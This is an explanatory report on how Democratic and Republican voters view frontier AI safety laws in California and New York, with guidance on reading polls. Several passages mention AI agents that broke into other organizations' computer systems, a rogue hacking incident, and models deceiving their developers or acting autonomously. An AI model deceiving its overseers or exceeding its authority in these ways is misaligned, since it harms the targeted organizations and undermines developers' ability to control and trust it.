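# Democratic voters and AI regulation: public opinion and partisan framing in 2025 and after

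## The laws, the politicians and how to read the polls

AI regulation became an issue in American party politics in 2025. Congress had left the industry almost unregulated, as an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) noted. California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed their own laws on the most powerful AI models, while Republicans in Washington looked for ways to stop states from doing so. Illinois has since passed one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Democrats behind the California and New York laws both ran for Congress in 2026. Polls and election returns are the main evidence on whether Democratic voters wanted such laws and cared enough for them to affect their votes, but readers can easily misread that evidence if they don't know what the laws require and how pollsters count Democrats.

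The laws cover less than the phrase "AI regulation" suggests. They contain frontier safety rules, which are legal duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They don't cover software that screens job applicants, faked videos of politicians or the electricity use of data centers. To define frontier models, lawmakers in both states started with the computing power used in training, when a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers by running it through huge amounts of data. The threshold is 10^26 operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Few companies can afford to exceed it, and the lawmakers meant to leave smaller firms alone.

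### Three bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills and in November 2026 won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). His first bill, SB 1047, was the most demanding of those discussed here.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a covered AI model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol that identified the tests to run. Before release, they would have had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a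 biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to find out who their customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who endorsed no particular bill in their final report in June 2025 but recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, and Newsom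 signed that bill exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Each company writes its own safety standard, since the state sets none, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company departs from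 it. SB 53 has no ban on release, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit.

SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, an incident was any of several events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its own developer can count without death or injury if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident at OpenAI, a gap that Wiener called a mistake.

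Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer, wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. He lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June 2026, as reported in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026). The act's history matters for reading polls. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The resulting amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with text that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word.

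New York's additions are mostly administrative. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, will collect incident reports and can write further rules. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), also stressed the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and the higher fines for repeat violations.

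| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Signed September 29, 2025 | Signed December 19, 2025; amendment signed March 27, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some costly modified versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
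| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine on a developer | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Text | California Legislature | AGORA | New York State Senate |

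SB 1047's percentage fines applied only where a violation did actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model at the bill's $100 million floor, they could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. New York's legislature put the same amounts in the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. A pollster who described the RAISE Act accurately in the summer of 2025 therefore described a tougher law than the one New York ended up with.

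### Reading a poll by party

Supporters of these bills often cite polls. In its reply to the veto, Wiener's office said that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047, but it did not name a pollster or give the wording of a question. Readers need both, among other details, to judge the claim.

Polls differ in the population they sample. A poll of adults includes people who cannot vote or have not registered, while a poll of registered voters leaves them out. A poll of likely voters includes only registered voters whom the pollster expects to turn out, based on their voting history, their stated plans or both, and each firm has its own formula. The choice of population matters most in primaries, where turnout is usually low. New York lets only registered Democrats vote in a Democratic primary, while California puts candidates of all parties on one primary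 ballot and sends the top two to the November election. A national sample of Democratic adults differs from both primary electorates.

Pollsters differ in whom they count as Democrats. In most national polls, people are Democrats if they say they are. Many Americans call themselves independents but, when pressed by an interviewer, say they lean toward one party. Some pollsters count these leaners as partisans and others count them as independents. Suppose a poll includes 300 self-described Democrats, 80% of whom favor a rule, and 150 Democratic leaners, 60% of whom do. The pollster can truthfully report Democratic support as 80% without the leaners or 73% with them. An apparent drop in Democratic support between two polls may be due only to this difference in counting.

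Pollsters use weighting to correct for people who are hard to reach. If college graduates make up half of a sample of 1,000 but only 35% of the population, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everybody else as 1.3. The overall figures then reflect the right mix of education, but they are only about as precise as those from 917 unweighted interviews. Real polls weight on many traits at once and usually lose more precision. Weighting the whole sample to match the country does not guarantee that the Democrats in it resemble Democrats nationally. They may, for instance, follow politics more closely and have firmer views on AI than most Democrats.

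On a subject as unfamiliar as AI regulation, it matters a good deal who paid for a poll and who wrote the questions. Few voters could say what SB 53 requires, so most of what they know when they answer comes from the description in the question. The question "Should companies publish safety plans for their most powerful AI models?" encourages people to say yes. Fewer will probably agree if it adds "even if this slows American companies in competition with China?" Neither wording is dishonest, but an advocacy group will tend to choose the first and an industry group the second, and either can withhold a disappointing result. Sponsored polls can still be useful, but the full questionnaire, including whatever people heard before the key question, is more informative than the headline percentage.

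Finally, there is plain sampling error. Take a poll of 1,000 people that includes 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* the number of people asked. With *p* at 50%, the whole sample of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 points, which is the figure a press release will normally quote. But for 350 Democrats the margin is 5.2 points, and for 350 Republicans it is the same.

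The gap between the two parties' figures is less certain than either figure, because both can be off. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if each figure has a margin of error of 5.2 points, the margin on the gap is √(5.2² + 5.2²), or about 7.4 points. Suppose 54% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans favor a rule. Chance alone could produce that 6-point gap even if the parties actually agree, but it would be unlikely to produce a 10-point gap. The margin on the gap falls to about 6 points when support is near 80% in both parties.

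Showing a trend takes an even larger difference. The partisan gap has to widen by more than about 10 points between two polls of this size to show that it grew, because the comparison uses four uncertain figures, one for each party in each poll. Much smaller changes are often described as the parties drifting apart.

A gap too small to stand out in one poll doesn't prove that the parties agree. If five separate polls each find Democrats 5 points ahead, the difference is probably real. The formula assumes an unweighted random sample. If weighting has cut the effective sample size by a third, the 7-point threshold becomes about 9. Many online polls use volunteers instead of a random sample, so their published margins are at best approximations. The margin of error also doesn't account for slanted wording.

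### Worry, support, trust and salience

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's office published a statement from Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. She said that the vast majority of voters "want their leaders to prioritize AI safety" and "don't trust companies" to do it unprompted. Her statement combines several views that a pollster would have to ask about separately.

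*Worry* is how concerned people are about AI or one of its effects. It does not imply support for any particular policy. A person may worry a great deal about losing their job to AI and have no view on whether developers should report incidents within 72 hours or 15 days.

*Support for a rule* is whether people favor a specific measure after hearing it described. People give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster, and sensible-sounding safety requirements tend to poll well on almost any subject. Support is therefore more informative when the question mentions a drawback or offers a real alternative.

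*Trust in the rule-maker* is confidence in whoever would write or enforce the rule, whether a state, Congress, a federal agency or the companies themselves. A lack of trust can conflict with support for regulation, as when a Democrat wants strict national rules but doesn't want the Trump administration to write them.

*Salience* is how much the issue matters to voters compared with other issues, whichever side they take. It is the hardest of the four to measure. Pollsters can ask people to name the country's most important problem, but this picks up only what is already on their minds. They can instead offer a list, but this reminds people of issues they might not have raised. They can also ask whether a candidate's position on AI would change someone's vote, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and a question that mentions only AI makes it seem more important than it will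 when they vote.

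## How worried Democrats and Republicans are about AI

In mid-2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. By autumn 2026, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to say it was moving too fast. Some of that shift is probably a real change of opinion, and some comes from pollsters asking different questions. None of these results measures support for a particular policy.

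### Where the parties met in 2025

The best record of worry by party comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Since 2021, it has used the same question to ask whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew rotates the order of the first two answers (Pew Research Center, 2026).

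Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, when 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 37% of all adults. The national figure rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2023, 46% of Democrats and about 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

Two years later the difference had disappeared. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) put the figures at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from June 9 to 15, 2025, using a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and counted leaners with the parties. In a sample that large, chance alone could produce a partisan gap of about 3 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The swing since 2023 was 14 points, as the Republican figure fell by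 9 points and the Democratic figure rose by 5. The national figure hardly moved in those two years, so it didn't reflect the change within the parties.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of all adults were concerned when Pew asked again in June 2026. It breaks the answers down by age but not by party, so the published party figures end in June 2025, before the events that might have divided the parties most.

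Pew's question is also very broad. A parent who dislikes chatbots doing homework and an engineer who fears losing control of a frontier model would both choose "more concerned than excited".

In an April 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 65% of Americans expected AI to increase the spread of false information (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The poll also found that 56% worried AI would threaten the future of humanity, including 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Hopes were low in both parties, with 29% of each expecting AI to make them more productive and about one in five expecting it to make people less lonely.

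A 7-point gap in a poll of ordinary size could be due to chance, but other polling from that year points the same way. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to do the economy more harm than good. The figures for harm to themselves personally were 30% and 23%. Democrats were probably already a little more worried than Republicans about some specific harms in 2025, even though the parties were level on Pew's general question.

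### Wider gaps on the pace of AI in 2026

In 2026 many pollsters asked whether AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the wording and party figures of several. In a Fox News poll in January, 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly". In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found a much wider gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in early October, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought so.

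Those gaps of 10, 22 and 23 points do not show a rise from Pew's 1 point, because the polls differ in their questions and samples. Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot can still think that the companies are going too fast. The other three polls asked about pace, but Fox asked about the use of AI, AP-NORC about its development in the United States, and YouGov about whether it was advancing too quickly. Fox and YouGov surveyed registered voters, while AP-NORC surveyed all adults and counted people who lean toward a party with that party.

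YouGov's own earlier polls are more useful for comparison. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and its July 2026 poll found 68% and 56%. YouGov reports the answers to both polls in the same terms as in October, so it probably asked the same question. Its early May 2026 poll worded the question slightly differently.

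| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Democrats saying too fast | Republicans saying too fast | Partisan gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | Registered voters | 64% | 54% | 10 | Hendrix |
| Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | Adult citizens | 77% | 68% | 9 | YouGov |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | Adult citizens | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov |
| Economist/YouGov, July 25–27 | Adult citizens | 68% | 56% | 12 | YouGov |
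| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Adults, leaners counted with parties | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | Registered voters | 82% | 59% | 23 | Hendrix |

The gap between the parties in YouGov's polls was 5 points at the end of May, 12 in July and 23 in October. Because of weighting, YouGov's margins of error are about 30% larger than those of simple random samples of the same size. If each party made up about a third of each sample, the gap would have to change by about 11 points between two polls before chance became an unlikely explanation. The rise from May to October is well beyond that threshold, while the rise from July to October is right at it.

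YouGov also switched from polling adult citizens to polling registered voters between July and October. Registered voters tend to follow politics more closely, so the switch may have widened the gap by itself. But an 18-point increase seems too large to be explained by the change of sample alone, and AP-NORC found nearly the same gap among all adults a week earlier.

More than half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast in every poll in the table. The parties may differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they see a danger. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in July that 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. But in a September YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Combining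 "somewhat" and "very" responses can hide a gap of that kind.

Republicans also expect more benefit from AI than Democrats do. In YouGov's late May poll, 46% of Republicans thought AI would affect their own lives positively and 28% negatively, while Democrats were more likely to expect harm than benefit. Republicans were also more willing than Democrats to trust AI in YouGov's February 2026 poll.

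### Questions repeated from 2025 to 2026

Few pollsters have asked the same question in both 2025 and 2026 and published the answers by party, which would be the clearest evidence of a growing gap. Gallup, working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives party figures only for trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Republicans remained the most trusting group, but their trust fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop of any party group. That doesn't fit the idea that Republicans simply warmed to AI while Democrats turned against it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that Americans as a whole had become more negative about AI.

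*Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, updated June 2026) has the most detailed series. Since April 18, 2024, Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has paid 11 new people a day to say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30 before the end of May 2026, so the public still leaned slightly in favor. A statistical search put the turning point around April 18, 2025, give or take a few weeks. Support was rising by about 0.4 points a year before then and fell by almost a full point a year afterwards.

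Democrats' and Republicans' views changed at different rates. From December 2024 onward, average support for developing AI was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Jones asked about support for AI rather than worry about it, but support should fall as worry rises. The timing roughly matches Pew's results, in which Republicans stopped being the more worried party sometime between 2023 and June 2025.

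The series has weaknesses. Jones recruits respondents through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and fewer than 5% of them are 65 or older. Eleven respondents a day is about 330 a month, so each party's monthly figure is based on a small sample. Changes over two years are more reliable than the exact month in which the lines crossed. The series still shows that the parties had begun to move apart on AI well before the summer of 2026.

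### Why the gap may have grown

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) investigated why AI had still not become a strongly polarizing issue by March 2026. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs. People who know little about a subject may have no partisan view of it until politicians give them one.

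That autumn, heads of AI companies, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower development. President Trump refused, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Democrats attacked his resistance to regulation in the midterms, as Hendrix recounts. Trump was worried about losing ground to China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The two polls with the widest partisan gaps on the pace of AI development both came after his remarks.

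Political scientists call a party's or leader's stated position a party cue. Perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown that these cues can change people's views, according to *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2021). The effect may be much weaker outside experiments. Many of the experiments used invented material, and when Skytte (2025) used real news coverage in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, most people barely changed their views on policy. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison) reports three experiments in which people followed their party much less after learning that lobbyists or donors had shaped its position. Republicans who suspect that technology money influenced Trump's position might therefore discount it.

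None of those three works is about AI, and the two experiments that are about AI do not show whether hearing from Trump makes Republicans less worried or Democrats more worried. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns (2024)* told people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates to see whether they would excuse their own side, then asked about regulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August to November 2026, had participants think about AI through a particular identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among four organizations.

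The YouGov figures fit poorly with the idea that Trump reassured his own voters. Between July and October, the share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly rose slightly, from 56% to 59%. The gap between the parties widened because the share of Democrats who thought so rose by 14 points. Trump may have prevented a larger rise among Republicans, or Democrats may have reacted against him, but figures for the two parties alone can't show which.

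Another possible explanation is the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems. The share of independents who were worried also rose, from 65% to 74%, in the same two YouGov polls. Independents have no party leader to follow, which suggests that the incidents had some effect of their own, although the change of sample may have contributed to the rise.

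But alarming news should worry both parties, and the last big shock, ChatGPT's release, seems to have brought them closer together on regulation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before the release, and about 500 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. The respondents were officials, not ordinary voters, and other events between the surveys may have affected their views. Still, if the incidents of 2026 pushed the parties apart, Democrats must have heard more about them or found them more alarming, or something must have calmed Republicans. Trump's remarks may have calmed them, in which case the incidents and his remarks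 together widened the gap.

Hatz and colleagues also found that officials of the two parties had similar expectations of what AI would do but differed considerably over policy. The same may be true of voters. Saying that AI is moving "too fast" is partly a judgment about policy, because it depends on what one thinks the country would lose by going slower. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but many, especially Trump voters, also gave priority to staying ahead of other countries. A Republican can fear AI but fear China more, which would help explain why the parties look alike when pollsters ask about risk in general but differ when they ask about speed.

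Control of the federal government may be an underlying cause. Jones noticed that Democrats became more worried than Republicans just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024, and suggested that people are more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party holds federal power. Pew's surveys fit this explanation, since Republicans were the more worried party under President Biden but not after Trump returned. Democrats have also become more skeptical than Republicans that the federal government will regulate AI well, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). However, one change of government is weak evidence for a general rule, and much else changed in AI during the same months.

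The parties' voters also differ in age, sex and education, which may explain some of the gap. In Jones's data, men support AI development more than women do, and Democrats include more women. Concern among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, rose from 47% in Pew's 2025 survey to 55% in its 2026 survey. But such differences can explain little of a sudden change in the gap. If people under 30 made up 20% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans, an 8-point rise among them would add 1.6 points to the Democratic figure and about 1 point to the Republican one, widening the gap by about half a point.

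Age differences also depend on the question asked. In Pew's 2026 survey, people 65 and older were the most concerned group, at 59%, but Jones finds that older people support AI development more than younger people do. Among the local officials, those with more education were both more worried about surveillance and more hopeful about innovation.

Eichen and colleagues tested for such differences in their 2025 poll, though on support for regulation rather than worry. They found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI. After they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology, party made no significant difference. But ideology is so closely tied to party in the United States that adjusting for it removes much of what people mean by a partisan divide, so the result doesn't show that age, gender and education explain the 12-point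 gap.

Pollsters could answer much of this with data they already hold. Pew could publish its June 2026 answers by party, which would show whether the gap on its question had opened before most of the summer's disclosures. YouGov or AP-NORC could reweight their Republican respondents to match their Democratic ones in age, sex and education, but not ideology, and see how much of the gap on pace remained.

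Separating Trump's influence from that of the incidents would take an experiment. Researchers could show one group a plain account of the break-ins, a second the argument about China with no name attached, and a third the same argument attributed to Trump. If Republicans became less worried only when they saw his name, that would be good evidence of a party cue. A second interview some weeks later would show whether the effect lasted. Testing Jones's idea would mean waiting until a Democrat is in the White House. If it is right, Republicans should then become the more worried party again.

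## Support for safety rules on the most powerful models

In nearly every poll, most Democrats favor safety rules for advanced AI, and they hardly differ from Republicans on testing models before release. The parties differ much more over slowing or stopping AI development. Many people who want strict rules reject a ban when a pollster offers both options, but advocates often treat support for rules and support for slowing or stopping AI as the same view. For example, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) wrote in a memo that voters in both parties support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI".

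### Regulation in general, named duties and slowdowns

Some polls ask whether people want more AI regulation in general and leave them to imagine what it would involve. Others ask about a specific requirement, such as testing a model before release, or about slowing or stopping development. A government could adopt safety requirements without a slowdown or halt, or the reverse. For example, a company could meet every requirement of California's SB 53 without slowing down.

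The clearest 2025 figure on Democratic voters' support for AI regulation in general comes from Navigator, a polling project with an advisory committee drawn from progressive groups and unions. In *Views of AI and data centers*, Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) reported that 60% of registered voters wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society, including 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Navigator used an online panel of volunteers to survey 1,000 registered voters in early December, with extra interviews in some groups. The 63% among Democrats is close to the 66% who favored strict government regulation in a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in April 2025.

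In a national survey by the polling firm Change Research in March 2025, 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", and 20% preferred fewer rules, even at greater risk. Democrats were the most likely to choose strict rules, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), which gives no exact figure for them. Because the strict option covers both safety and fairness, someone worried about biased hiring software could choose it without thinking about frontier models.

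The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a much wider partisan gap in 2026 when it asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said "too little" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). In the summer wave, the figures were 80% and 58% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The center recruits its panel by random sampling, so its figures deserve more weight than those from volunteer panels. But the question is partly about the government's record, and a Republican who wanted more rules might still hesitate to say that the Trump administration had done too little.

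The main national poll of 2025 on specific duties for AI companies was conducted by the Bullfinch Group for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. It interviewed 1,700 registered voters online in September. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 79% said companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them, and 10% said they should not. In the published questionnaire, this question follows one about whether AI could soon help people build biological or nuclear weapons or blackmail users, which probably made respondents more likely to say yes. The document does not break down the results by party.

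The duty in that question is also stricter than any in SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. Neither law requires a developer to prove that a model is safe, and experts disagree about what such a proof would look like.

Questions about the pace of AI development also drew large majorities in 2025, though some were really about care. In a Fox News poll in December, 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) wrote in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose caution, but gave no percentages by party. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together and drew its 1,001 respondents at random from a national voter file, so the sponsor and sample raise little concern. The wording is a bigger problem, because almost nobody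 opposes being careful, and even an AI company executive could choose that answer without planning to delay anything.

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported similar results from a Harris poll in May, in which 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, asked more directly about a halt. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

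### Polls on the state laws

Polling on SB 53 itself is scarce. The closest poll comes from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. It reported that 56% of respondents in Republican Representative Jay Obernolte's California district opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. One Republican-held district is a poor guide to the views of California's Democrats.

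Beacon Research polled 1,002 registered New York voters online about the RAISE Act in May 2025, a month before the legislature passed it. In *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges*, Shelter (2025), who heads Beacon, reported that 87% of Democrats, 82% of Republicans and 71% of unaffiliated voters supported the bill. Beacon is the Democratic half of the team that conducts the Fox News polls, but it ran this poll without a Republican partner. The article was marked as sponsored content and urged legislators to pass the bill. It doesn't identify who paid or include the question's wording.

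Shelter described the bill as requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks before release and to add reasonable safeguards if they found any. If respondents heard a similar description, they were judging the bill as it stood before the amendment. The article doesn't mention any argument against the bill. The poll is fair evidence that Democrats liked the idea of the RAISE Act, but 87% is probably close to the highest support that any wording would produce.

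MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* found similar support in the summer of 2026, with 75% of voters supporting a package of rules then before the legislature and 13% opposing it. At least 77% supported each of the nine provisions it tested individually, including reporting requirements, internal checks, public disclosure and fines. This suggests that voters liked the bill's contents as well as the general idea. Anthropic, one of the companies that such laws regulate, sponsored the poll. It has a commercial interest in the rules, though not the usual industry interest in finding low support for them.

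A University of Maryland survey is more useful for comparing the parties. It found that 78% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans supported letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. Overall support was 78%, compared with 77% in 2024. SB 53 requires no such audit, so here too majorities in both parties favored more regulation than California has enacted.

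### The off switch and other questions from June 2026

The most detailed recent survey comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates rules against catastrophic AI risks and says it wants to use public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online volunteer panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints every question, so readers can see how the answers changed with the wording.

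| What people favored | Form of the question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | Agree or disagree | 88% | 83% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | Agree or disagree | 84% | 83% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | 72% | 72% |
| A formal safety review before release | Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | 64% | 66% |
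| Government testing for national security risks | Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | 56% | 65% |
| Mandatory guardrails over no regulation | Choice of two policies | 82% | 77% |
| Required government review over voluntary review | Choice of two policies | 70% | 62% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation | Choice of two policies | 73% | 56% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI over mandatory guardrails | Choice of two policies | 26% | 18% |

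The off switch was the most popular proposal in the survey and also the vaguest. The institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledges that the question did not specify a mechanism. An off switch could mean cutting the power to a data center, withdrawing a model from customers or controlling access to the specialized chips that it runs on. Each has its own drawbacks, and respondents were not told about them. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act includes an off switch.

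Agree/disagree questions tend to produce higher figures partly because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, especially if they have no firm view or want to finish quickly. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Suppose 60 people in 100 favor a rule, 20 oppose it and 20 have no opinion. If half of those with no opinion and a quarter of the opponents agree out of habit, the pollster will report 75% support. Asking people to choose between two described policies removes most of this effect, because neither answer is simply a yes.

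A pollster can also estimate how much people's tendency to agree with any statement affects the results by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build powerful systems without an off switch. If 88% of one half want the switch and 30% of the other half agree that companies may do without it, that tendency is affecting some answers. The institute's published questionnaire has no reversed statement.

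Agree/disagree questions also leave out alternatives. Among Democrats, 84% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it, which sounds like a conditional ban. When the institute asked Democrats to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and mandatory guardrails, only 26% chose the ban and 64% chose the guardrails. The two bans aren't identical, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. Still, many Democrats who would accept a halt in principle evidently prefer a milder option when offered one.

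A choice between policies can also produce a high figure if the other option is unpopular. The same temporary ban won 26% of Democrats when the alternative was guardrails and 73% when the alternative was no regulation. Neither figure measures Democratic support for a ban in general, so anyone quoting one needs to name the alternative.

The institute's questions comparing guardrails with no regulation or with a ban described the guardrails as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, and named no drawback. When the alternative was no regulation, 78% of all voters chose guardrails, without being told that guardrails might slow innovation. The institute's report says that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", which is true of several of them but not of these.

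The question about a bill requiring tests before release is a better measure of support because respondents heard both that the bill would stop dangerous systems from causing large-scale harm and that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. In each party, 72% supported it, while 15% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans opposed it.

The institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible", which fits the questions on testing and control. With about 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans in the sample, the 5-point gap on the off switch could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point gap on banning more powerful AI instead of leaving it unregulated could not. Like the polls on whether AI is moving too fast, the survey found the parties closer on making AI safe than on holding back its development.

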